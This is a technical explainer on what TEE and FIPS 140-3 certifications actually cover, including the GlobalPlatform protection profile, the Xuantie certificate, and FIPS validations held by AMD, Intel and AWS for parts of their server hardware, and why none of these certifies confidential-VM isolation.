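Outsiders cannot check exactly which attacks a TEE must currently resist. The profile contains only an extract of the attack catalogue, and GlobalPlatform restricts the full document to members of its attack experts' group. The catalogue also changes more often than the profile. GlobalPlatform's *Certification Program Updates* lists version 1.9 of the catalogue in October 2023 and version 2.0 in February 2024, both extended to cover microcontrollers. The Xuantie evaluation used version 1.8.1, although its certificate dates from April 2024. Two TEEs certified against profile 1.3 may therefore have been tested against different attacks.

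ANSSI limits international recognition of products evaluated against the profile to EAL2, under both the worldwide and the European agreement, so recognition doesn't cover the TEE-specific part. In an announcement a month later, GlobalPlatform (2015) claimed "EAL2+" for the European agreement, but ANSSI is the better authority because it issued the certificate.

### GlobalPlatform's own scheme

A vendor can also have a TEE evaluated against the same profile through GlobalPlatform, which accredits the laboratories and issues the certificates. GlobalPlatform's *Security Certification* page assigns TEE products to Enhanced, the higher of the scheme's two levels. Another GlobalPlatform page mentions "three security levels" without naming them. This discrepancy hardly matters for a TEE, because the profile specifies the attacker that the TEE must resist.

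The most detailed public rules date from 2017. T-Head's certificate was issued under a later version, 2.0, but its form has boxes for the same main categories.

A full certificate means that the laboratory found no significant residual vulnerability. If the laboratory did find any, GlobalPlatform can refuse certification or issue a restricted certificate. With a restricted certificate, the vendor and GlobalPlatform write a risk analysis for the product's users, and the vendor plans a revised version that reduces or removes the vulnerabilities. Buyers can therefore tell from the type of certificate whether they need to ask about remaining vulnerabilities.

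Vendors who change a certified product may be able to use one of two procedures that are shorter than a full evaluation. In a delta evaluation, the vendor describes every change and its effect on security, the laboratory recommends how much to re-examine, and GlobalPlatform decides whether to allow the shorter procedure. A fast-track evaluation is for changes that do not affect security. GlobalPlatform reviews the vendor's written justification, and there is no laboratory testing. Both procedures produce a "derived" certificate that expires on the same day as the original, by default three years after the full evaluation. The scope and testing sections of a fast-track report are empty, so buyers need the original for that information.

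The 2017 rules also allow a TEE's parts to be certified separately, typically the chip (with its built-in start-up code) and the trusted operating system. Different laboratories can examine the two at the same time, and a phone maker can reuse both results. But a part cannot conform to the profile, because the profile describes a whole TEE. The assembled product still needs to be evaluated, and if GlobalPlatform revokes a part's certificate, it reviews every TEE certificate that relied on the revoked one.

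### How it differs from a national certificate

A national certificate against the profile covers all of EAL2, including version control and delivery procedures, plus AVA_TEE.2. GlobalPlatform designed its own evaluation method to cut the "paperwork overhead". Its report on Xuantie gives only the vulnerability-analysis level, not an EAL, and excludes T-Head's development and manufacturing sites from the scope. However, the laboratory reviewed the source code of the TEE's software, which EAL2 does not require. GlobalPlatform's evaluation may well examine the product more closely than a plain EAL2 evaluation does, and the vendor's procedures less closely.

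Outside the phone industry, governments recognise national certificates up to EAL2, while acceptance of GlobalPlatform's certificates depends on its reputation and its accreditation as a certification body under ISO/IEC 17065. Vendors can ask GlobalPlatform to accept a national certificate, but the national scheme must have signed an agreement and joined the attack experts' group, and a laboratory that GlobalPlatform accredits must have done the evaluation. The scheme must also help GlobalPlatform manage the risk if new attacks appear later.

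### Reading the Xuantie certificate

Certificate GP-TEE-2024/01, issued on 4 April 2024, covers Xuantie TEE version 1.0 on T-Head's TH1520 chip. DPLS Lab in Beijing did a full evaluation against the core profile. The certificate's entry for modules is "None", so the certification does not cover protection against someone restoring old data.

The report includes checksums, or digital fingerprints, that identify the product's hardware description and four pieces of software: the start-up code in the chip, the bootloader, the trusted firmware and the TEE itself. GlobalPlatform states that a product that deviates from these components in any way is outside the evaluated configuration. If T-Head fixes a bug in the bootloader, the fixed product is not certified until T-Head obtains a derived certificate.

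Xuantie checks its firmware with 2048-bit RSA signatures, a key length that GlobalPlatform's own recommendations deprecated from 1 January 2024, three months before the chip was certified. GlobalPlatform knew of no actual weakness and granted a full certificate, but users must make sure that 2048-bit keys suit their purpose and take other measures if not. The chip also offers three operations based on SHA-1, an older hash function. The laboratory left them out of the evaluation, and the report advises developers not to use them.

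The scope section excludes the ordinary operating system, all peripherals and the external memory chips. It also excludes the sites and procedures for the five phases from design to device assembly, including the third, in which T-Head sets the chip's root key. A factory employee who copied root keys could defeat the protected storage on the chips that use them, and this evaluation would not have detected the copying.

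DPLS Lab concluded that the product resists an Enhanced-Basic attacker. The lab reported that T-Head had corrected every vulnerability found in the code review and tests, or that a specific analysis had ruled it out. The conclusion holds only if users follow three guidance documents, for chip integrators, application developers and end users, and meet conditions on the product's surroundings. For example, developers must copy data out of shared memory before relying on it. Otherwise, software on the ordinary side could change the data between two readings, which can create a vulnerability even in a TEE that passed every test.

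### Who else holds certificates

Trustonic, a company that supplies TEE software to phone makers, obtained the first Common Criteria certificate for a TEE on 16 March 2017. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* lists the product as Kinibi v311A on the Exynos 7870, a Samsung phone chip, at EAL2 with AVA_TEE.2. Trustonic said in an announcement carried by GlobalPlatform that its technology was in more than 750 million devices. The certificate covered one version on one chip, so most of those devices cannot have contained the certified product. A later version, Kinibi-510a-V007, completed evaluation in April 2022, according to the Dutch certification scheme, NSCIB (2022).

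Huawei and Samsung also obtained certificates in the Netherlands. TÜV Rheinland Nederland certified Huawei's iTrustee v5.0 at EAL2 with AVA_TEE.2 on 19 December 2019, and the certificate expired five years later. Samsung's certificate is at the same level and has a 2019 number, and sec-certs links it to a security target for TrustWare 3.0.

It is hard to say how many TEEs have been certified, because vendors decide whether GlobalPlatform publishes their certificates, and GlobalPlatform removes expired or withdrawn products from its public list. The certificate numbers suggest a small total. A report from GlobalPlatform (2019), dated 3 December, covers the third certificate of that year, and Xuantie's was the first of 2024. If the numbers run in order, GlobalPlatform had certified only a handful of TEEs by the end of November 2019. According to its annual report, 16 billion devices have shipped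 with TEEs built to its specifications. One certificate can cover a chip used in millions of phones, but a TEE can also be built to the specifications, and described as "based on GlobalPlatform", without being tested by a laboratory.

### Could the profile cover a server?

Much of the profile would also apply to servers that run confidential virtual machines. These machines need protection from the hypervisor, much as a trusted application needs protection from Android, and customers' machines need protection from each other. Servers also need secure start-up and good random numbers. The problem is the conditions that the profile sets for the TEE's environment.

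| Condition | On a phone | On a rented server |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever builds the TEE into a device follows the security guidelines | The phone maker | The server maker and perhaps the cloud provider |
| The TEE stays protected between delivery and first use, and staff apply the guidelines | The phone maker and its suppliers | The cloud provider's staff |
| Keys handled outside the TEE stay secret | The phone maker and the providers of services such as payments | The chipmaker, the customer and perhaps the cloud provider |
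| A responsible body identifies and signs each application | The phone maker | Unclear, since customers bring their own code |

On a phone, the parties in the middle column want the TEE to work. But the provider would have to satisfy at least one of the conditions in a cloud, even though the customer wants to keep the provider out.

The signing condition is also a poor fit for cloud computing. Xuantie accepts a trusted application if the signature matches the device maker's certificate. Cloud customers want to run software that neither the chipmaker nor the provider has seen, and to confirm for themselves that the right software is running. They need remote attestation for that, which the laboratory did not test when it evaluated Xuantie against the core profile.

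Xuantie's evaluated functions also omit the memory encryption that server TEEs rely on, and its external memory chips were outside the scope of the evaluation. In the cloud, the optional rollback module would be almost essential, because the provider controls the disks and can restore an old copy of the data at any time.

The scoring would also need to change for cloud servers. GlobalPlatform's table gives extra points for difficulty to an attack that must be repeated on each device, which is reasonable for phones spread among a million people. But a cloud technician has permission to open thousands of servers, and one of them may hold a whole hospital's records. An attack that takes a day per machine is worthwhile against that server, even if it is too slow to use against many phones. Evaluators who applied the phone table unchanged could set aside the attacks that cloud customers fear most.

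GlobalPlatform could write a module for attestation, as it did for biometrics. But modules add to the core profile, so the conditions about trustworthy integrators and signers would still apply. A server profile would probably need a new core that lists the operator as an attacker.

At least one vendor has used a profile other than GlobalPlatform's. MediaTek makes a TEE that relies on a hypervisor for isolation, and the change history in its security target records a switch to a "virtualization server PP" in February 2022 (MediaTek, 2022). The Dutch scheme issued its report on the product in January 2023 (NSCIB, 2023). A server virtualisation profile suits the hypervisor, but such a profile normally assumes that the hypervisor is trusted, and customers of confidential virtual machines do not want to trust it.

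GlobalPlatform now lists attestation among its priorities for TEEs, with AI and agent-based computing as intended uses. It also plans TEE Core 2.0, a new generation of its core TEE specifications, and a "Micro-TEE" for a broader range of devices. It is already developing requirements for cars. It has not announced a protection profile for servers.

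## What does a FIPS 140-3 validation test?

A FIPS 140-3 validation tests whether a cryptographic module meets a fixed list of requirements for its design, its handling of keys and, in hardware, its physical protection. Unlike Common Criteria, FIPS 140-3 has no security target and no attack score. The vendor chooses which of four levels to aim for, and the laboratory checks the module against the requirements for that level.

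The technical part of FIPS 140-3, officially titled *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (NIST, 2019), is only three pages long because it refers readers to two international standards. ISO/IEC 19790:2012 contains the requirements and ISO/IEC 24759:2017 the tests. NIST modifies both through its SP 800-140 documents, which include the list of approved algorithms. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, ISO sells its texts to individual users, and NIST has only a limited number of copies to give away. Most people must therefore pay to read the requirements, although anyone can look up a certificate for free. ISO/IEC (2025) published a new edition of the requirements in February 2025, but NIST's page, updated that November, still names the 2012 edition.

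The test standard breaks the requirements into "assertions", statements that must be true of the module. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024) explains that each assertion comes with instructions for the tester and a list of evidence the vendor must supply. Suppose an assertion requires the module to reject altered firmware. The vendor documents the signature check, and the tester might change one byte of a firmware package, try to load it and confirm that the module rejects it.

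FIPS 140-3 validation is conformance testing, and NIST states in the standard that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". Validation may not show whether a module resists an attack that none of the assertions covers.

### The eleven requirement areas

| Area | What the tester checks |
|---|---|
| Module specification | Where the cryptographic boundary runs, what lies inside it and which algorithms the module uses |
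| Interfaces | Whether data and commands pass only through the documented ports |
| Roles, services and authentication | Who may use each service, and how the module recognises them |
| Software and firmware security | Whether the module detects changes to its own code |
| Operating environment | The operating system under a software module, and its access controls |
| Physical security | How well the enclosure reveals or resists tampering |
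| Non-invasive security | Defences against side-channel attacks, such as measuring power use |
| Sensitive security parameter management | How the module creates, stores, transfers and erases keys and other secrets |
| Self-tests | Whether the module checks its own cryptography and stops if a check fails |
| Life-cycle assurance | Version control, design documents, delivery and user guidance |
| Mitigation of other attacks | Any further defences that the vendor claims |

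The cryptographic boundary separates what the laboratory tested from everything else in the product. Thales TCT, a vendor of cryptographic hardware, gives the example of a server with a cryptographic card. If the card is the validated module, the rest of the server lies outside the boundary.

Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026) shows several of these areas in practice. It describes a Level 3 hardware security module, a dedicated device that stores keys and uses them on behalf of other computers. Hard, opaque epoxy covers the module's circuits. The policy gives a range of 0°C to 95°C for testing the epoxy's hardness, since a coating that is tough at room temperature might crack in the cold or soften in the heat. Attackers can also use extreme temperatures or voltages to make a chip miscalculate, so the module shuts down below 2°C,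 above 95°C, or when its supply voltage is outside 8 to 14.5 volts.

For authentication, the vendor has to show that an attacker is very unlikely to succeed by guessing. The nShield accepts a type of login key with 128 bits of strength and can process about 2^20 commands a minute. An attacker who guesses at full speed for a minute therefore succeeds with a probability of about 2^20 × 2^−128 = 2^−108, far below the threshold of one in 100,000 that Entrust cites.

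At start-up, the card verifies the signatures on its firmware and runs known-answer tests, in which it calculates a result and compares it with a stored answer. It repeats most of these tests every 24 hours. If one fails, the card enters an error state and needs a reboot.

### The four levels

| Level | Physical security | Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | None required |
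| 2 | Evidence of tampering, through coatings, seals or pick-resistant locks | By role, such as "administrator" |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating, a response if someone opens a cover, and protection against extreme temperatures and voltages or tests under them | By individual identity |
| 4 | Detection of tampering from any direction, with immediate erasure of secrets, and active protection against extreme conditions | By individual identity, with more than one factor |

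Vendors' summaries sometimes overstate the differences between levels. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* presents responses to voltage and temperature changes as a feature of Level 4, but the nShield has them at Level 3. SafeLogic, which sells validated software, points out that the encryption is equally strong at all four levels.

A module gets a separate level in each area, and its overall level is the lowest of these. A module that reaches Level 2 in authentication and Level 3 in every other area is a Level 2 module. Averaging the levels would let a vendor offset weak authentication with stronger physical protection, such as thicker epoxy, which would not stop an attacker who got in through the login.

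"N/A" means that an area's requirements do not apply to the module, so the area does not affect the overall level. Software has no casing of its own, so its physical security is N/A. The nShield's operating environment is N/A because Entrust classes it as "limited", a term for modules that accept only controlled changes to their code. The nShield also has N/A for "other attacks".

Non-invasive security is N/A for the nShield, although NIST described these requirements as the main change in FIPS 140-3. NIST's revised test metrics for this area have been in draft since August 2021. The nShield's Level 3 validation is therefore not evidence that nobody can extract a key by measuring the card's power consumption.

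### A software library and a hardware security module

The Go Cryptographic Module, a library for programs written in Go, received NIST certificate 5581 in November 2026. The certificate shows how much information the overall security level can leave out.

| | Go Cryptographic Module | Entrust nShield 5s |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Software library | Card with its own processor |
| Overall level | 1 | 3 |
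| Physical security | N/A | Epoxy coating and automatic shutdown |
| Non-invasive security | N/A | N/A |
| Authentication | None required at this level | Individual login keys and smartcards |
| Where the keys are in use | The memory of the host computer | The card |

On an ordinary server, an administrator who controls the operating system can read the memory of any program that uses the Go library, including its keys. That administrator cannot simply copy keys out of an nShield, because in its validated configuration the card does not export secret or private keys unencrypted. Inside its boundary, though, the card stores some of its long-term keys unencrypted in flash memory, so the epoxy and the enclosure are much of what protects those keys from a thief with a probe.

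### Algorithm and entropy tests

Module validation also uses results from two other NIST programmes. The Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP) checks an implementation of an algorithm by comparing its outputs for a set of test inputs with the expected ones. The testing laboratory atsec, in *Cryptographic Testing*, describes this as a prerequisite for module testing.

Each CAVP certificate covers one implementation. The nShield has four because its main library, its remote-login library and two bootloader implementations contain separate code. AES, the standard encryption algorithm, appears under two of the certificates because one library's AES could have a bug that the other's doesn't.

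Entropy Source Validation (ESV) covers randomness, because even a 256-bit key can be easy to guess if the process that generated it was predictable. According to the policy, the nShield's physical noise generator produces 0.89 bits of entropy (unpredictability) per output bit. The card feeds 520 output bits into its random number generator. These contain about 520 × 0.89 = 463 bits of entropy, well above the 256 it needs.

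Software has to find randomness elsewhere. The Linux supplier CIQ uses small variations in processor timing, and its *FIPS Certification Status* lists five entropy certificates for this method. These are separate from the module certificates, so a buyer who wants to know where the randomness in a module's keys comes from has to look up both.

### Approved mode

Many modules can also run algorithms or services that NIST has not approved. In approved mode, a module offers only the services that its validation allows. Users cannot rely on the validation when a module runs outside this mode, even though it is the same product.

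An administrator puts an nShield card in approved mode by creating a "Security World" (Entrust's name for a managed set of keys) with the FIPS Level 3 setting. A command then shows whether the mode is active. Switching the card to a non-compliant mode requires first erasing its unprotected secrets, which prevents keys created under strict rules from being used under looser ones.

"Approved" is slightly broader than it sounds, because the nShield's policy also permits the Brainpool elliptic curves, which it classes as non-approved but allowed. The nShield generates symmetric keys by a "vendor-affirmed" method, which means Entrust declares that the method conforms but has no CAVP certificate for it.

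### Sub-chip and hybrid modules

A cryptographic boundary can enclose just part of a chip. A sub-chip module is a block of circuitry, perhaps with its own firmware, that does the cryptography for a larger processor. Its certificate does not cover the processor's other cores or the circuits that isolate programs from each other. Atsec's list of validations includes Qualcomm's Crypto Engine Core, a Level 1 hardware module that appears to be an example.

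A hybrid module combines software or firmware with separate hardware, such as a library and an accelerator that does some of its work. The module's boundary must include both. The validation covers only the tested combination, so it does not extend to the same library running with a different accelerator.

These types matter for TEEs because the processor does much more than cryptography. Buyers who read that a chip "contains a FIPS-validated module" need to find out how much of the chip lies inside the module's boundary.

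### How to read a certificate

The certificate page on NIST's website lists the level, caveats, algorithms and expiry date. The security policy, a longer public document written by the vendor, gives the details. The nShield's security policy is 73 pages long, but a buyer can learn most of what matters by checking five things in order.

A FIPS 140-3 validation covers only what is inside the module's boundary, which can be smaller than the product on sale. Entrust, for example, sells the nShield both as a card and inside a network appliance, the nShield 5c. The boundary in both cases is the card, so the validation does not cover the rest of the appliance.

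The policy lists two variants of the card as the tested versions, each with main firmware 13.4.5. A card with any other firmware does not match this policy. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources* confirms that several hardware models can share a certificate under certain conditions. For software, the tested version includes the operating system and processor. NIST's rules let vendors or users affirm that a module works on other platforms, but Hurst (2026) points out in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that a module on such a platform is still outside the tested configuration.

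The third check is whether the approved services include the operation the buyer needs. Hurst collected 854 FIPS 140-3 module records and found that only 23 covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two new algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. The policy may also exclude protocols built on the approved algorithms. Entrust's policy states that neither the CAVP nor the CMVP tested any part of the SSH remote-login protocol beyond its approved algorithms and key derivation.

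The caveats come fourth. These are the main ones in NIST's *Caveats*, in simplified wording:

| Caveat | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No caveat about the mode | The module can run only in approved mode |
| When operated in approved mode | The module also has a non-approved mode, and the user must avoid it |
| When installed and configured as the policy specifies | Without this configuration, the product is not a validated module |
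| With tamper-evident seals installed | Approved mode requires the seals to be in place |
| Interim validation | The CMVP reviewed the submission only for completeness |
| Bound to, or containing, another module | The validation also involves another module, which has its own certificate |
| No assurance of the strength of generated keys | The randomness comes from outside the boundary, and the CMVP did not evaluate it |
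| No assurance about externally loaded keys | The module may use keys made elsewhere, which could be weak |

The Go module has the caveats about approved mode and externally loaded keys. Neither indicates a defect. The second applies because a library cannot verify that a key supplied by another program is strong.

Each certificate also has an expiry date, which NIST calls the sunset date. Certificates normally last five years, and interim ones last two. The Go module's certificate expires on 12 November 2031.

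Even when all five match, the product still has to use the module. Hurst notes that one program can contain several copies of the OpenSSL cryptographic library, with different parts of the program calling different copies. The manufacturer may be the only one who knows which copy handles a given operation and whether an update replaces them all.

### Validated, algorithm-tested, in process and compliant

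A validated module has a certificate from the CMVP. Vendors use several other terms that sound similar and mean less.

An algorithm-tested product has passed the CAVP tests, so its algorithms give correct results, but nobody has necessarily checked how it protects keys or authenticates users. The library PQCryptoLib-Core was at this stage in August 2026, and the announcement was headlined *PQCryptoLib-Core v3.5.1 Achieves NIST CAVP Certification*. A hurried buyer could easily have mistaken this for a module validation. The library later obtained one, and Hurst's December list gives its certificate number as 5587.

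"In process" means that the laboratory has finished its tests and the CMVP has yet to decide. If a module is "under test", the laboratory is still testing it. NIST does not have detailed information about the modules on its under-test list, so an entry there shows little more than that a testing contract exists.

Different versions of a product can have different statuses. In July 2026, CIQ had a validated kernel module for version 9.2 of its Linux distribution, while the module for version 9.6 had been in process since October 2025. In February 2026, version 1.26.0 of the Go module had its algorithm certificate while version 1.0.0 was under review at the CMVP, according to Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026).

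"FIPS compliant" is usually the vendor's own description. It may mean that the product uses someone else's validated module, or only that the vendor believes it followed the standard. A buyer should ask for the certificate number and check the module's name and version against NIST's list of validated modules.

### The end of FIPS 140-2

The previous standard, FIPS 140-2, dates from 2001, and its certificates could be used for new systems until 21 September 2026. The CMVP then moved them to its Historical list. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) dates the move to 21 September, while NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* dates it to 22 September.

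Under NIST's rule, US and Canadian agencies may keep using modules on the Historical list in existing systems but may not choose them for new ones. The transition page also supports buying more of them for existing systems, but FIPS 140-3 tells agencies not to base procurement decisions on that list. These statements are consistent if an agency may buy a replacement card for a system it already runs but needs a module with an active certificate for a new one.

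FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, gives two options to suppliers whose FIPS 140-3 module is still in the validation process. They can move to that module early or stay with the historical one, but they must track either choice as a risk.

### What no level tests

FIPS 140-3 does not test whether a confidential virtual machine is isolated from a hostile hypervisor. The closest requirements are those for the operational environment, which at Level 1 rely on the operating system to keep other programs away from the keys. They do not cover attacks from the underlying system.

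Suppose a hospital runs the Go module in a confidential virtual machine on a rented server. The module encrypts patient records correctly, but its keys are in the virtual machine's memory, and they stay secret only if the TEE stops the hypervisor from reading that memory.

Validating the processor's own cryptography would not show that the trusted execution environment as a whole is secure, whether the module is in an AMD server processor or an NVIDIA H100 GPU. For example, a validated module can correctly sign an attestation report that is wrong because the firmware measured the wrong code.

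## Which server processors with confidential computing hold certificates, and for what?

AMD, Intel and Amazon Web Services (AWS) hold FIPS 140-3 certificates for cryptographic parts of their server hardware. None of these certificates covers the isolation that stops a hypervisor from reading a confidential virtual machine. A hospital that rents an AMD server can check which of the chip's encryption and signing functions a laboratory tested, but it can't use the certificate to assess that isolation.

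| Module | NIST certificate | Issued | Level | What the module does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD coprocessor, "Genoa" | 4941 | 15 January 2025 | 1 | Checks one signature at start-up |
| Intel QuickAssist Provider | 5032 | 26 June 2025 | 1 | Speeds up the OpenSSL library |
| AMD coprocessor, "Turin" | 5085 | 22 October 2025 | 1 | General cryptography for other parts of the chip |
| AWS Nitro Card Security Engine | 5310 | 4 June 2026 | 1 | AES encryption and hashing |

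Few more certificates seem to be on the way. NIST's under-test list, updated on 28 November, had 226 entries (NIST, 2026), and its in-process list, updated on 30 November, had 181 (NIST, 2026). No visible entry on either list names an Intel Xeon, AMD EPYC, IBM Z or Huawei processor, or Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture. NIST hides one entry on the first list and nine on the second, and these could include a server processor.

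NIST's lists cover only cryptography. ANSSI reported in October 2025 that no server TEE with remote attestation had been through a Common Criteria evaluation. That was more than a year ago, and a vendor could have obtained a certificate since then, for example under the EUCC. GlobalPlatform's public list is a weaker guide because vendors choose whether to appear on it.

### AMD "Genoa": one signature check at start-up

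SEV-SNP depends on the AMD Secure Processor, a controller inside the chip. According to heise online's *AMD plugs security leaks in crypto coprocessor and TPM*, this controller secures start-up and provides a hardware root of trust. It has its own cryptographic coprocessor, and AMD's FIPS certificates cover that coprocessor, not SEV-SNP.

"Genoa" is the code name of AMD's fourth-generation EPYC server processors. In its security policy for the Genoa module, AMD (2025) puts three things inside the cryptographic boundary: a small firmware program and the circuits for two algorithms, RSA and SHA-384. Even the processor core that runs the program is outside. The module does its work in four steps:

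1. When the server powers on, the bootloader loads the module into memory.
2. The module tests its two algorithms against known answers and checks that nobody has altered its firmware.
3. The bootloader passes it a database of keys, a public key and a signature, and the module checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the module removes itself from memory and stays inactive until the next reset.

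The validated module has stopped running by the time a customer starts a confidential virtual machine. It also does not generate keys or random numbers, encrypt data or sign anything, so it cannot be the component that encrypts the customer's memory or signs the attestation report.

The check still has some security value. The key database presumably holds the keys that the chip uses to verify other firmware, so an attacker who could replace the database might get the chip to accept forged firmware. But the check is only one of many steps in securing the chip, and the certificate doesn't cover the others.

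NIST's *Certificate #4941* (2025) describes the module as supporting the "EPYC 9000 Series", but only seven models were tested: the 9354, 9554, 9654, 9B14, 9R14, 9V74 and 9V84. AMD does not claim that the module works on any others.

Even one of those seven chips may lack a working validated module, because the server maker has to reserve space for it and set a particular bit in the chip's configuration during production. An administrator can check with the Linux command `dmidecode`, which shows "FipsStatus: PASS" if the module is present and passed its tests. A blank or "FAIL" means the module is missing or switched off. Running the command requires full administrator rights on the server itself. Cloud customers normally have such rights only inside their virtual machines, so they would probably have to rely on what the provider tells them.

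### AMD "Turin": a larger module, but not SEV-SNP

AMD put much more inside the boundary for the next generation, "Turin".

| | Genoa | Turin |
|---|---|---|
| Tested processors | Seven EPYC models | One, the EPYC 9B45 |
| Hardware inside the boundary | RSA and SHA-384 circuits | Arm Cortex-A5 core, random-number hardware, security block, cryptographic coprocessor, fuses |
| When it runs | Once per start-up | Whenever other firmware calls it |
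| Generates keys | No | Yes |
| Non-approved services | None | Many |
| Areas above Level 1 | None | Firmware security (Level 3), life-cycle assurance (Level 2) |

The Arm core is a small controller, unrelated to Arm's own confidential computing design. According to the Turin policy (AMD, 2025), all the module's hardware sits on one of the smaller dies inside the processor package. The module can encrypt data, calculate hashes, generate keys, make and check signatures, and supply random numbers. SEV-SNP needs functions of this kind, so it matters whether its three main parts fall inside the module's boundary.

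The engine that encrypts a virtual machine's memory appears to be outside the module. AMD does not include it among the module's hardware. The module also responds to individual requests, exchanging data with the rest of the chip through a small internal memory, whereas memory encryption has to work continuously on everything that passes between the processor and main memory. CIRCL's *CVE-2023-31355 (GCVE-0-2023-31355)* (2024), a vulnerability record for earlier EPYC chips, describes a flaw that let a malicious hypervisor overwrite a virtual machine's "UMC seed" and possibly read memory from a virtual machine that had been shut down. UMC is AMD's abbreviation for its memory controller, which suggests that the encryption happens there.

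The SEV-SNP firmware, which manages the protected virtual machines, also seems to be outside the module's boundary. AMD never mentions SEV-SNP in the policy. The boundary contains two pieces of firmware that together form a cryptographic library. One is permanently stored in the chip, and the other loads from a separate flash chip at start-up, after the module has checked its signature. AMD calls the programs that use this library "calling applications" and places them outside the module, although they run on the same chip.

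The SEV-SNP firmware writes the attestation report, apparently outside the Turin module's boundary. The module can make ECDSA signatures, a common type of digital signature, and the firmware may well use it to sign the report. The signing operation is approved if the caller supplies the whole message, but non-approved if the caller supplies only its hash. AMD does not state which method the firmware uses, or whether it uses the module at all. A buyer therefore cannot assume that the signature on an attestation report comes from a validated operation.

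Both certificates give little assurance against someone who can physically probe the chip. NIST's *Certificate #5085* (2025) lists non-invasive security, which covers side-channel attacks, as "N/A", as does the certificate for Genoa. The physical protection AMD claims for Turin is an opaque coating on the chip.

The module's security also depends on the parts around it. heise online reports a high-severity flaw in the Secure Processor, where poor access control let attackers with elevated privileges reach the coprocessor's registers and interfere with its key handling.

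### Why some of Turin's functions are non-approved

Two functions that AMD lists as non-approved sound like parts of attestation: deterministic ECDSA key generation, and a memory measurement that uses SHA-384 with a non-standard starting value. AMD doesn't explain why either is non-approved, but its description of the approved methods suggests likely reasons.

For approved key generation, the module takes fresh random bits from its approved generator, so it produces a different key each time. A deterministic method produces the same key whenever it gets the same input. This can be useful in a module like Turin's, which keeps no keys when the power is off, because the chip can recreate a key without storing it. But a deterministic method does not match the one AMD cites from NIST's signature standard.

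The measurement has a similar problem. The SHA-384 standard prescribes a fixed starting value. A chip that starts from a different value performs the same steps but computes a different function, so NIST's tests of standard SHA-384 don't apply. AMD describes the measurement as "PCR-based". PCRs, or platform configuration registers, usually hold a running record of the software a machine has loaded.

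Both functions may be secure, since "non-approved" means only that the validation does not cover them. AMD does not link either function to SEV-SNP, and an ordinary secure start-up could use both.

A larger group of functions is non-approved because of how AMD built the module. The module has three layers of commands, and only the top layer offers approved services. Firmware that calls the lower layers directly uses the same AES circuits, but the validation doesn't cover that use. The module keeps the keys for approved and non-approved services separate. After each request to the top layer, it sets an indicator to 2 if the service was approved. The firmware that made the request can read the indicator, but AMD describes no way for a cloud customer to see it.

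AMD seems to seek these validations routinely for the coprocessor, whatever chip it is in. The laboratory that tested both modules, atsec, lists at least 13 AMD validations since the end of 2022, mostly for PC chips. The latest two, which atsec dates to 13 November 2026, are for "Granite Ridge" and "Phoenix2". Neither the Genoa nor the Turin certificate covers third-generation EPYC processors, which also support SEV-SNP.

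### Intel: an accelerator, PC chips and network hardware

Intel's validated module for servers is the QuickAssist Provider. QuickAssist is an accelerator that Intel builds into many Xeon processors. The Provider connects it to the OpenSSL library and sends each operation either to the accelerator or to optimised software, according to sec-certs' *Intel® QuickAssist Technology (QAT) Provider*. It could speed up a website's encrypted connections, for example. The Provider does not affect whether TDX keeps a virtual machine's memory secret, and an administrator could use it with TDX switched off.

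Buyers should rely on NIST's list of certifications rather than Intel's own web page. Intel's page gives the Provider's expiry date as 25 June 2026, but NIST's *Certificate #5032* gives it as 25 June 2030. Intel's page also still shows an older chipset module as active, although the expiry date beside it is in March 2024.

None of the entries for Intel's modules in progress mentions SGX or TDX. Those under test include cryptographic modules for Arrow Lake, Lunar Lake, Panther Lake and Wildcat Lake PC processors. Most of the others appear to be parts of network and storage hardware, including two versions of an "Inline Crypto Engine" and two of a module for encrypting data on its way to solid-state drives. NIST's in-process list shows that these last four modules are waiting for the laboratory to resubmit them. Google has modules with the same names under test, so the two companies may share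 a design. Another Intel module, for the control functions of a network card, reached the final stage of review on 14 May 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

### AWS: the encryption engine on a Nitro card

Nitro is the family of cards and software that AWS uses to run its virtual machines. AWS designs this hardware itself, so it can seek certificates without waiting for a processor maker.

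The boundary that AWS (2026) describes contains an encryption engine on the Nitro card's main chip and the software library that controls it. The module encrypts with AES and calculates hashes. The boundary excludes the hypervisor and the mechanisms that separate one customer from another, so the certificate does not establish whether AWS's own staff could reach a running virtual machine.

The laboratory tested only two chips, the AL7 and AL8. AWS affirms that the module also works on the AL5+, AL10, AL11 and AL12, but notes that the CMVP makes no statement about them. The AL5+, now only affirmed by AWS, was the version on the previous certificate, number 3739, which sec-certs' *AWS Nitro Card Security Engine* dates to October 2020.

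That certificate expired on 28 October 2025, about seven months before NIST issued the new one. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for the module shows that the new version was already in the queue by May 2025. AWS's customers could have kept using the same service during the gap between the two certificates for the card's encryption.

AWS has two more Nitro modules under test, one for networking and one for encrypting storage traffic. Judging by their names, validating them would mean that validated cryptography protects more of the data entering and leaving a server, but the validation would still not cover the isolation inside it.

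### IBM, Arm and Chinese vendors

IBM holds certificates at a much higher level, but for hardware security modules. atsec lists IBM's 4769 and 4770 cards at Level 4, and two versions of the 4770 were under review again in November 2026. A bank can put such a card in an IBM Z mainframe and keep its most important keys there, but the rating does not cover the mainframe's processor or the programs running on it.

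IBM Z has two kinds of isolation that buyers could confuse. Partitioning (PR/SM) divides one mainframe into several separate machines. Secure Execution protects a virtual machine from the hypervisor that runs it, so it is the closer equivalent of SEV-SNP and TDX. IBM has obtained Common Criteria certificates for PR/SM on earlier mainframes. These are evidence that one partition cannot read another's data, provided the partitioning software is trustworthy. Secure Execution is meant to protect data even if the hypervisor is malicious, which is a stronger claim and would need its own evaluation.

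IBM's FIPS certificates can cause similar confusion. Atsec's list includes the module "z/VM Version 7 Release 2 System SSL". z/VM is a hypervisor, but the module is only the part that handles encrypted connections.

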